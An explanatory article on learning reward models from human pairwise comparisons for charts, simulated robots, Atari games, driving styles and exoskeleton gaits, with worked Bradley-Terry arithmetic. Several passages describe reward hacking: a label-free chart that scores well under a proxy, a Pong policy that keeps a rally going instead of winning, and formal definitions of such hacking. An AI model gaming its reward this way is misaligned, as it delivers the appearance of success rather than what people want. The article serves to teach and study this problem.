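# Learning rewards from human comparisons outside language models: images, robots, charts and design parameters

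## How a reward is learned from comparisons

Reward learning from comparisons is a family of machine-learning methods for goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. A person, called a rater, looks at two or more outputs of a system, such as pictures, clips of a robot walking or drafts of a chart, and judges which is better. Each judgment is called a comparison. A computer then fits a function, called a reward model, that scores every output and gives higher scores to those people are likely to prefer. An optimiser looks for outputs that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the system in training, called the policy, learns by trial and error to earn a high score. The policy might be a robot controller or an image generator.

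RLHF predates the chatbots that made it famous. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace its modern form to two independent 2011 papers on learning behaviour from preferences, and they list applications in games, robotics and image generation. Its later success with text raises the question of whether to expect similar gains for images, machines and designs.

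### Why raters compare instead of scoring

People use rating scales differently. When asked to score a chart from 1 to 10, one rater may give a 7 where another gives a 5, some raters score everything high, and one person's standard can drift within an afternoon. Asking raters to compare two charts instead cancels much of this variation, because a generous rater is generous to both.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured the difference between scoring and comparing in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each experiment had a hundred participants, who were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two items. The researchers turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger, then counted the mistakes. Taglines and search results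 have no true answer, so for those two tasks "error" means how often people disagreed with each other.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
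| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate in every row. The accuracy margin was wide for circles and distances, which have a right answer, but only two percentage points for taglines, the task closest to a question of taste. This difference matters for pictures and charts.

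Comparisons can work better than scores, even though sorting a list of scores also produces comparisons. Shah and colleagues suggest that comparing two items is a different and easier task than scoring each one and checking which number is bigger. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought the method to modern neural networks with experiments on simulated robots and video games. They chose comparisons over scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

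A comparison yields only one bit of information, while a rating from 0 to 100 has about a hundred possible answers. In Shah and colleagues' statistical analysis, both methods improve at the same rate as more judgments are collected, so comparisons are more accurate only when their noise is low enough. They advise testing both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from 6 for 4 designs to 190 for 20.

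Comparisons also don't measure absolute quality. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures with 100 participants, warns that "better" is not always the same as "good". Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, makes the same point about text, where raters may be choosing between two wrong answers. If every chart in the collection is bad, the reward model learns which charts are least bad.

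Researchers still disagree about whether to collect ratings or comparisons. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) note that most published findings favour comparisons, but argue for collecting both. Ratings are quick enough to sort a large field, but the best items bunch up at the top of the scale, where comparisons can separate them. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) describes using the two formats in the same way. Fageot and colleagues tested the combination on simulated answers with a known truth, so their results show that it can help, but not how often it does with real raters.

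### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each item a positive strength p, and item A beats item B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, shows the short step to the form now in use. Write each strength as the exponential of a score r, divide top and bottom by exp(r(A)), and the result is

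P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1.1 gives 75%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. Chess players know the idea from Elo ratings, where the gap between two players predicts who wins.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. A score of 3.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and zero does not mark a boundary between good and bad. Software has to set the level by convention, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled their scores to average zero.

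Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a common extension that multiplies the gap between two outputs' scores by a reliability number β, which is larger for raters whose choices follow the scores closely. Doubling every score and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged, so a wide spread of scores may mean that some outputs are far better than others, or only that the raters were consistent.

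To fit the scores, a computer minimises the logistic loss. For one comparison this is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is small when the model gave the rater's actual choice a high probability and large when it did not. Minimising the average loss over all comparisons is the same as finding the scores under which the observed choices are most probable.

The model is a simplification. In its basic form, the chance that a rater prefers the lower-scoring item falls towards zero as the gap in scores grows, but real people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. A harder problem is that giving each item one number forces preferences into a consistent order, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. Lambert objects in *Lecture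 8* that real preferences drift, depend on how the question is framed, and mix many qualities that a reward model reduces to one scale. Raters also disagree with each other, and a single score averages over them.

### What the score can see

Bradley and Terry gave each item its own score. That is enough to rank a fixed set of designs, but a reward model also has to score designs no rater has seen, so it must compute the score from the design itself. There are two main ways to do this, and much of what happens outside text depends on which one researchers choose.

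A feature-based reward starts from a short list of quantities that a designer has decided to measure. The score is a weighted sum,

r(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

where each φ is a measured feature and each w is a weight that the computer learns. For a robot, the software adds up the features over every moment of a movement. The form is old but current: *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), on robots that learn from people, still uses it, with features that may come from a person, a learning algorithm or a language model. Because the features are fixed, fitting the weights reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two items' features, which any statistics package can do.

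The other way is to let a neural network read the raw image or video. Its layers turn the pixels into a long list of numbers, and the last layer computes the score from them with the same kind of weighted sum as before. Liu and colleagues write out the equivalent for text. The list is much longer (768 numbers in the small version of the language model GPT-2, 8,192 in the largest LLaMA model they tabulate), and training produced it, so no designer can say what each entry measures.

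A feature-based reward has few weights, so a few dozen well-chosen comparisons can narrow them down considerably, and anyone can read them afterwards. However, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) points out that the choice of features limits which rewards a computer can learn, however powerful the function on top of them. If the designer leaves out colour, no number of comparisons will teach the model about it. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) adds that robots will inevitably meet tasks whose relevant features nobody programmed. A network doesn't depend on a hand-chosen list of features, but Kaufmann and colleagues warn that, because each answer carries so little information, it can attribute people's choices to the wrong cause, such as a background that happened to appear in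 the winning clips.

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) trained a neural network to produce the reward function's features from a user's comparisons, and tested them against hand-coded features in a driving task.

### A worked example

For example, two drafts of the same chart might differ in two features, the number of overlapping labels and the share of the frame that the data fill. Draft A has 1 overlapping label and its data fill 0.6 of the frame. Draft B has 4 overlapping labels and its data fill 0.8. Earlier comparisons might have produced a weight of −0.5 for each overlapping label and +2 for the share of the frame.

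Draft A scores −0.5 × 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 0.7. Draft B scores −0.5 × 4 + 2 × 0.8 = −0.4. The gap is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is 0.75, so the model predicts that a rater will choose A three times out of four.

Now a rater chooses B, which the model had given a probability of 0.25. The loss is −log 0.25, about 1.39, against 0.29 had the rater chosen A. A standard way to reduce the loss is to take a small step down its slope. Each weight changes by the step size, times the probability the model gave the rejected draft, times the difference in that feature between the chosen and the rejected draft. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on overlaps rises by 0.1 × 0.75 × 3 = 0.225, and the weight on the frame by 0.1 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.015. The new weights are −0.275 and 2.015. The gap between the drafts' scores shrinks from 1.1 to 0.42, and the predicted chance that a rater chooses A falls from 75% to 60%.

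If the rater had chosen A, as expected, the same rule would have raised the prediction only from 75% to 79%, because an expected answer changes the prediction less than a surprising one. Fageot and colleagues prove more generally that, in a family of models that includes Bradley-Terry, a new comparison raises the fitted gap if the answer is above the model's prediction and lowers it if the answer is below. They also show that, with a suitable penalty on extreme weights, one answer can shift the scores only by a bounded amount. In practice, a computer refits the model to all the comparisons together, and a single odd answer among thousands has little effect.

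Nearly all of the change was in the overlap weight. This is partly because of the units, since the drafts differ by 3 labels but only 0.2 of a frame, and rescaling the features would make the change less lopsided. A more fundamental problem is that the rater may have preferred B for its typeface. The model has no feature for typefaces, so it can fit the choice only by giving less weight to overlapping labels.

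The same arithmetic can also be used to choose which pair to show next. According to Liu and colleagues, a comparison is most informative when the two items differ a lot in their features and the model is unsure of the outcome. For a given difference in features, the information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. A 75:25 pair gives three quarters as much information as an even pair, and a 95:5 pair gives about a fifth. Choosing pairs this way is called active querying, and it matters most when one person has to supply every answer.

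### What people do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is ranking. A system produces many candidates, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one or few. The system that produced the candidates does not change.

A second use of the reward model is to search for good parameter settings. A photo filter may have six sliders, and a chart may have a dozen layout settings. An optimiser can try combinations until it finds one that the reward model scores highly. This requires training only the reward model.

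The most ambitious use is to train a policy, so that it produces high-scoring outputs from the start. Engineers usually add a penalty for straying from the policy they began with. The quantity to maximise is

average score − τ × KL(policy, starting policy)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's spread of outputs has moved from the original one, and τ sets how much that costs. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution: the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(r/τ) and rescales. For the two drafts above, with their gap of 1.1, a τ of 1 makes A three times as likely relative to B as it was before training. A τ of 0.1 makes it about 60,000 times as likely. The same solution allows a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves and skips the separate reward model.

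The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, which means raising the reward model's score without producing what people prefer. This is easy to do in the chart example. Deleting every label and stretching the data across the whole frame gives 0 overlaps and a full frame, which scores 2.0 under the original weights. The model predicts that this unreadable chart will beat draft A 79% of the time. No earlier comparison contradicted that prediction, because no rater had seen a chart without labels.

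Formal definitions of reward hacking set different thresholds. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a stand-in reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. It proves that, across all policies, including those that act at random, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant and therefore useless as a guide. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical threshold, under which hacking occurs when the optimised policy does worse on the true reward than the policy it started from. This definition fits the penalty well, since keeping the policy near its starting point limits how far the true reward can fall.

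Held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training for which the reward model predicts the winner, does not reveal any of this, because those comparisons come from the same kind of output as the training data and optimisation moves away from it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the typical course, in which the learned score keeps climbing while true preference levels off and may then fall. The same problem affects ranking, because a longer list of candidates gives the reward model more chances to pick one it overrates. The remedy is to collect new human judgements of the optimised outputs.

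### The language-model recipe

The best-known example of this method is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3, its earlier text generator. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers that the team trained GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between 4 and 9 machine-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking. The team fitted a reward model to those comparisons with the logistic loss above. Finally, it trained the policy by reinforcement learning to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting from the model trained by imitation.

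Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

Some of that gain came from the imitation stage, not from comparisons. A fairer measure of what the comparisons added is InstructGPT's 73% win rate against a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on the written answers.

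Newer methods have partly replaced this recipe. DPO does not use a reward model, other AI systems supply many of the comparisons, and for mathematics and code developers often use verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the answer. Liu and colleagues regard verifiable rewards as a complement to RLHF, since a program can check a proof but cannot assess tone or style. Most questions about how a picture should look cannot be checked this way either.

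### Three meanings of transfer

To say that the success with text "transfers" to other fields can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The procedure transfers to a new domain if raters can compare examples there, a computer can fit a score to their choices, an optimiser can raise that score, and people then prefer the result to what they would have had otherwise. The last step matters most, because a reward model can predict people's choices well without leading to better charts.

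A reward model transfers if it works for people or tasks other than those it was fitted to. Ouyang and colleagues tested transfer between people by splitting their contractors into five groups, training on four and predicting the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for the groups in the training data. The loss is small, particularly as two contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. But all the contractors worked on the same project, so the study does not show how well the model would predict the choices of a broader public. A colour filter tuned to one person's taste can succeed for that person without transferring to anyone else.

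The gain transfers if people prefer the optimised output by a margin similar to the one in text. This is the hardest kind of transfer to establish, because a win rate depends on the baseline. InstructGPT's win rate is 85%, 73% or 71%, depending on which baseline is used. An 85% win rate for optimised charts over randomly generated ones is therefore not comparable with InstructGPT's 85% over GPT-3, and any claim about the size of a gain has to include the baseline.

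## Simulated robots and Atari games trained from human choices

Simulated robots and video games offer a baseline that text lacks, because their designers have already written a reward, such as the distance a robot covers or the points a player scores. Researchers can hide this true reward, train a policy on comparisons alone, and measure how close it comes to one trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues did this in their 2017 experiments.

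### Three processes at once

The experiments covered eight robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and seven Atari games. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The policy acts in the simulator or game, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. Software picks pairs of clips from the recordings, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a rater, who chooses the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell".
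3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far and passes its updated scores back to the first process.

The reward model scores every moment of a clip and adds up the scores, and the Bradley-Terry formula then compares the two totals. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the software discards "can't tell" answers. Clips worked much better than single frames, which would have required significantly more comparisons to get the same robot results.

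For Atari, the reward model took as input four consecutive screens with the score blacked out. For the robots, it used the simulator's measurements, while the raters watched video. The team dropped the benchmark's penalty for large motor forces because raters could not see those forces.

The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, each fitted to a different random sample of the comparisons, and the average of their predictions served as the reward. For active querying, the software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent raters the ones on which the networks' predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues called this selection method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

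*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reports that disagreement among an ensemble of networks is still the most common way to choose pairs for neural reward models, although training several large networks takes a lot of computation. The paper's alternative trains one network and tracks uncertainty along a small number of directions in which its parameters can vary. It needed no more comparisons than the ensemble and ran much faster.

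### How close people came to the true reward

Raters gave 700 comparisons for a robot task and 5,500 for an Atari game. Most raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, though one of the researchers made the comparisons for two of the robots. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so each task needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of a person's time.

The contractors followed instructions that defined what counted as good. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to use its height as a tiebreaker. These experiments therefore test whether comparisons can convey a known goal, and provide little evidence about the contractors' own tastes.

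On the robot tasks, training on 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. The team also tested synthetic labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as synthetic ones, depending on the task, except on Ant, a walking robot, where human answers clearly worked better. The instructions had asked people to prefer an upright robot, and this guided learning better than the bonus for staying upright in the benchmark's own reward.

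The Atari results were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, a policy that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it earns little true reward to learn from. Raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the resulting policy beat one trained on the true reward with a comparable algorithm. In Qbert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Breakout and Space Invaders, even policies trained on synthetic labels never matched those trained on the true reward. In most games, human answers worked as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as a set of synthetic labels 40% smaller.

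Each result from human choices comes from a single training run, while each of the other curves averages three or five runs. A win or loss on any one game is therefore weak evidence, and the overall pattern is more reliable.

The team also taught behaviours for which no reward existed. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. A running robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro car learned to stay level with the traffic from about 1,300. The method is meant for cases like these, but the researchers did the judging themselves and the evidence is a set of videos. Videos are fairly good evidence of a backflip but would be much weaker evidence of a graceful walk.

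### Why the comparisons had to continue

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, a policy trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept up the same rally indefinitely.

This is the same kind of reward hacking as in the chart without labels. Early clips come from a policy that acts almost at random, so raters never see the situations that a better policy reaches. New comparisons of the policy's current behaviour correct the reward model's errors in those situations before they grow. In the main robot experiments, the team collected a quarter of the comparisons from the untrained policy and the rest during training, at a gradually falling rate.

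The problem remains when a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and never acts in the simulator during training, as in many newer methods. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fitted a Bradley-Terry reward in two tasks with a simulated walking robot. The predicted rewards bunched in the middle of the range, and policies chosen with them earned substantially less true reward than policies chosen with the true reward.

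### PEBBLE and the one-legged walk

Hundreds of comparisons per behaviour is a lot to ask of one person, so *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number with two changes. An untrained robot mostly flails, which gives raters little to choose between. PEBBLE therefore has the policy explore on its own first, with a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so that the first clips raters see are more varied. PEBBLE also keeps all of the policy's past experience and rescores it whenever the reward model changes, so the policy can keep learning from it.

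PEBBLE used 1,400 synthetic labels to match a policy trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. The team's reimplementation of the 2017 method, given at least as many labels, did not match its own true-reward baseline. PEBBLE also matched true-reward training on six simulated robot-arm tasks.

The researchers then acted as raters themselves, for at most an hour per behaviour. Hopper learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, whereas the 2017 experiment used 900. This does not mean that PEBBLE is 18 times as efficient, because different people taught the two robots and nobody measured which flip was better.

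Training Walker, a two-legged robot, on the benchmark's own reward produced a policy that earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. With 200 human comparisons, the researchers got a natural walk on both legs. The "true" reward is only what the benchmark's designers wrote down, so a program that answers comparisons using that reward would not have marked the one-legged walk as worse.

### Programs that answer for people

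Even so, most later results rely on such programs, mainly because human labeling is slow. At four seconds per answer, one person would need more than 15 hours to label 1,400 comparisons for each of ten training runs, which together produce a single line on a graph. Synthetic labels are instant, and the hidden reward gives an exact measure of success. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a follow-up that combined comparisons with examples of human play, used synthetic labels to speed up its experiments.

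Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) note in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that most preference research in robotics still uses a reward function in place of people, apart from a few demonstrations such as teaching a robot to lift its left leg. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also call this common practice. Their method starts from ten labelled pairs and spreads those labels to similar clips, but in the main benchmarks a program supplies the original ten labels.

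A program that never makes a mistake is an unrealistic rater. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark of two walking and two robot-arm tasks in which the program has one of five human weaknesses:

- It chooses with Bradley-Terry randomness, so close calls are nearly coin flips.
- It gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- It skips a pair when neither clip shows anything worthwhile.
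- It declares a tie when the two totals are close.
- It gives more weight to the end of a clip, so that a moment ten steps before the end counts for only about a third as much as the last one.

Both PEBBLE and the 2017 method did fairly well when the answers were correct, but often did badly when some were wrong. Declaring ties or skipping pairs did not cause the same harm. On the hardest walking task, a program that did so was more useful than one that always picked a winner. This suggests that an interface should let people say "about the same" instead of forcing a choice.

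*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses the scheme to make simulated users more lifelike, at two noise levels that change 16% and 28% of the labels.

Real error rates appear to be similar. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had ten reinforcement-learning experts compare clips of Hopper, using almost the same instructions that the 2017 contractors received. 12.8% of the experts' pairwise answers disagreed with the true reward.

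B-Pref's 10% error rate does not account for people who may depart from the true reward in a consistent direction. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots, and in some kinds of pairs most of them preferred the clip with the lower true reward because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. The interface displayed each clip's total true reward for use when a volunteer could not decide, so their answers were not fully independent of it.

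Collecting more comparisons averages out random mistakes, but it doesn't remove a shared dislike of clumsy movement. That dislike isn't necessarily an error. If people prefer the smoother robot, a benchmark that grades policies on the hidden reward will count a policy that satisfies them as a failure. Synthetic labels can show that an algorithm recovers a reward efficiently, but they can't show whether people would like the resulting behavior.

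### Comparing groups of clips

Another way to save a rater's time is to collect more from each judgment. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (2022), Zhang, Carroll and colleagues displayed a robot's states as dots on a map, with similar states close together. The rater circles groups of dots and ranks the groups, and the software turns the ranking into many pairwise comparisons. This method reached the baseline's best result about 2.5 times as fast in one task and about 7 times as fast in another.

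Those speed-ups were measured mostly with simulated users, which the team calibrated against a few sessions with a real person. The baseline also compared single frames, which had already proved much less informative than clips in the 2017 experiments.

Kompatscher and colleagues extended the idea to video and tested it on people. One side of their screen shows all the sampled clips in a circular chart, arranged in a hierarchy, and clicking an outer segment selects a whole family of similar movements. Grey lines mark suggested comparisons, where the reward networks' predictions differ, and coloured lines mark comparisons the user has already made. In a linked view on the other side, the user watches two groups of clips, moves or removes any that don't belong, and chooses the better group.

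If the groups contain 5 and 8 clips, the software records 8 pairwise preferences, enough for every clip to appear at least once. When the team tried recording all 40 possible pairs, the policies often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

The ten experts' task was to teach Hopper to move forward. Each spent 21 minutes using this interface and 21 minutes using ordinary pairwise comparison, in varied order.

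| | Pairwise | Groupwise |
|---|---|---|
| Average true reward of the trained policy | 648 | 1,043 |
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |

The study's reported improvement of about 60% is the difference between simulator scores of 648 and 1,043 for how well Hopper hopped after equal time with each tool. The scores do not measure whether people preferred the resulting movement. Groupwise comparison produced the better policy in seven of the ten sessions, but the sample was small and Kompatscher and colleagues do not claim statistical significance.

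The experts also supplied 86.7% more preferences with the groupwise tool. This figure counts the pairs that the software derived, so the experts did not necessarily make 86.7% more decisions.

The separate 69% figure in the paper's abstract comes from simulated users across six tasks. The simulated groupwise user chose which groups to compare by looking at their true rewards, an advantage no real person has. When the team limited every method to the same number of preferences, the groupwise method's lead over pairwise comparison was no longer statistically significant. Most of the benefit may therefore come from collecting more preferences per minute. The experts found the groupwise tool more useful but harder to use, and one described it as more mentally demanding.

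### Reward collected or decisions made

All of these systems are built on the assumption that a rater prefers the clip with the larger sum of rewards, called its partial return. People may instead judge how good the decisions in the clip were. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, updated April 2026) illustrates the difference with a driving game. The player loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin, and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the game.

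Suppose a car starts 10 moves from the goal. In clip A it drives three moves in the wrong direction and picks up a coin. In clip B it drives three moves towards the goal. The partial return is −3 + 1 = −2 for A and −3 for B, so the usual model predicts that a rater will choose A with probability σ(1), or 73%. Many people would choose B because the car ends closer to the goal.

A second model captures this by including the car's prospects. Write V for the total reward that perfect play would collect from a given position onwards. The change in expected return is then

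sum of rewards in the clip + V(end) − V(start)

At the start, V is 50 − 10 = 40. Clip B ends 7 moves from the goal, where V is 43, so its change is −3 + 43 − 40 = 0. Clip A ends 13 moves away, where V is 37, so its change is −2 + 37 − 40 = −5. The predicted chance that a rater chooses A falls below 1%.

A third model uses regret, which adds up how much worse each action in the clip was than the best action available. When actions have predictable results, as here, regret ranks clips exactly as the change in expected return does, but the rankings can differ when results depend on chance. In another version of the game, tunnels have random exits, and at one exit the car hits a sheep and loses 50 points. If a driver takes a foolish gamble on a tunnel and comes out next to the goal, the change in expected return is high, but so is the regret.

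A wrong assumption about how raters choose distorts the learned reward. If a rater chooses B and the algorithm assumes partial return, it must infer that B's three moves earned more than A's three moves and a coin. It may then learn that coins are bad or that certain stretches of road are valuable in themselves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work in which the regret model fitted a set of human preferences better than partial return did and produced rewards closer to what people wanted.

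The 2017 experiments show some signs of the same problem. The contractors' instructions said to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which steers people towards judging partial return. The Enduro raters still gave the agent credit for getting closer to a car it had not yet passed. This looks more like a judgment about prospects, though it happened to help in this case.

The usual response is to change the algorithm's model of people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to change how people answer, without changing what they want, and tested three ways of doing it:

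- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret. People then followed the intended model closely, but this requires knowing the true reward, so it only proves that the idea can work.
- **Training.** Subjects learned to judge by one of the models before they began. This also worked well in the domain where they had trained. In a follow-up with a new domain, training had no effect for one of the models, possibly because the task was too tiring.
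- **Rewording the question.** This is the cheapest option. It moved answers in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings.

Getting people to follow a preference model does not guarantee a better reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, also describes the training experiment, in which each subject compared 50 pairs of clips. Rewards learned from people trained to judge by regret led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned from an untrained control group. Training people to judge by partial return, as most of the systems above assume people do, gave comparatively poor results.

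This difficulty has mostly not arisen in chatbot training, because a rater who compares two complete answers is judging a single step, where the models are largely the same. The difference between the models matters when a clip shows only part of a longer task, as clips of robots usually do.

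## Driving styles and walking gaits: rewards built from chosen features

The neural reward models used to train simulated robots and Atari players needed hundreds or thousands of comparisons per behaviour. A passenger who wants a car to drive more gently won't answer that many questions, nor will someone who has to walk in a machine before each answer. Researchers who study driving styles and walking gaits therefore give the computer less to learn, usually the weights of a few driving features or the best values of a few gait settings.

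A reward copied from people's own driving can be wrong, because they may not want an autonomous car to drive as they do. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, cite an earlier experiment in which people thought they wanted a car that drove like them but actually wanted a more defensive one.

### A probability for every set of weights

*Active preference-based learning of reward functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method for driving, and *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) derives it step by step. The method fits a reward based on features. Basu and colleagues used a version with seven features: closeness to the centre of the lane, position relative to the edge of the road, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, being in the right-hand lane, and not reversing.

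Sadigh's algorithm keeps a probability for every possible set of weights, whereas the chart example kept one estimate of each weight and adjusted it after every answer. At the start, all weight vectors w of length 1 or less are equally likely. The limit on length doesn't rule out any ranking, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number never changes which clip scores higher.

Φ(A) and Φ(B) are the feature totals of two clips, and φ is the difference Φ(A) − Φ(B). If the true weights were w, the probability of choosing A under the Bradley-Terry model would be σ(w·φ).

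Bayes' rule then says how to revise the probability of each w after the rater chooses A:

new p(w) ∝ old p(w) × σ(w·φ)

If the rater chooses B, the sign of φ flips. After many answers, the probability of w is proportional to the product of these factors, so most of the probability ends up on weights that predicted the rater's choices well.

Suppose there are only two features, distance to other cars and speed. Clip A scores 3 for distance and 1 for speed, and clip B scores 1 and 3, so φ = (2, −2). If raters never made mistakes, choosing A would prove that distance matters more than speed and rule out half of the possible weights. Since raters do make mistakes, the update makes that half less probable but doesn't rule it out.

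The table shows three candidate weight vectors that start out equally likely. In the second question, the rater gives up 4 units of speed for 2 more units of distance, so φ = (2, −4).

| Weights (distance, speed) | At the start | After choosing A | After the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 33% | 51% | 78% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 33% | 33% | 20% |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 33% | 15% | 2% |

The first answer counted mainly against the speed-loving candidate. The second also counted against the balanced one, because it meant giving up more speed for each unit of distance gained. Cieran, a tool for designing colour maps, uses the same update.

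### Composing the next question

Sadigh's software composes each question rather than picking it from a fixed list, choosing where the cars start, how the other car moves and which two trajectories to show. It aims to remove as much "volume" as possible, meaning the total probability that the update takes away before rescaling. Since nobody knows the answer in advance, the software maximises the smaller of the amounts that the two possible answers would remove. This favours pairs that split the remaining weights roughly in half.

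Taken literally, the criterion gives two identical clips the highest possible score, even though the answer would provide no information about w. The two amounts always add up to 1, so the smaller one can't exceed a half, and identical clips reach exactly a half because every w gives them even odds. In practice, the software avoids this problem because it replaces σ(w·φ) with a simpler function, min(1, exp(w·φ)), which Sadigh adopted to speed up the computation. With that function, identical clips remove nothing. Basu and colleagues mention an alternative criterion, information gain, which measures how much an answer should reduce the uncertainty about the weights. It also gives identical clips a value of zero.

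Sadigh proves that choosing one question at a time in this way is not much worse than planning the whole sequence. With three times as many questions as the best possible strategy, it removes at least 95% as much volume. The proof does not account for errors in the computer's sampling or in its search for good pairs, and it doesn't guarantee much progress if the available trajectories are uninformative.

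In simulated driving with synthetic labels, the method found the right reward faster than methods that chose pairs passively or picked them from a ready-made set. In a later study with real people, it learned very similar rewards for different participants. This suggests that they shared standards of driving, but it also makes the study a weak test of whether the method can distinguish individual tastes.

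### Step length in an exoskeleton

Comfort in an exoskeleton is more personal. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) worked with Atalante, a motorised lower-body frame with 12 powered joints that walks for people who can't. Engineers could compute stable gaits but had no method for finding a comfortable one. The team also measured how much energy the wearers used, but this did not indicate which gaits they preferred, because the machine does the walking.

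Their algorithm, CoSpar, searches a library of precomputed gaits. It gives each gait its own score rather than learning a weight for step length, because a weight could only mean "longer is better" or "shorter is better", and most people's favourite is probably somewhere in between. A Gaussian process links the scores by assuming that gaits with similar settings feel similar, so an answer about a 12 cm step also shifts the estimate for a 13 cm step.

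CoSpar chooses the next gait by randomly drawing a score curve that is plausible given the answers so far and picking the gait that scores highest on it. Early on, the plausible curves differ widely, so the trials are spread out. As the curves become more similar, the trials concentrate on the gaits the wearer seems to like.

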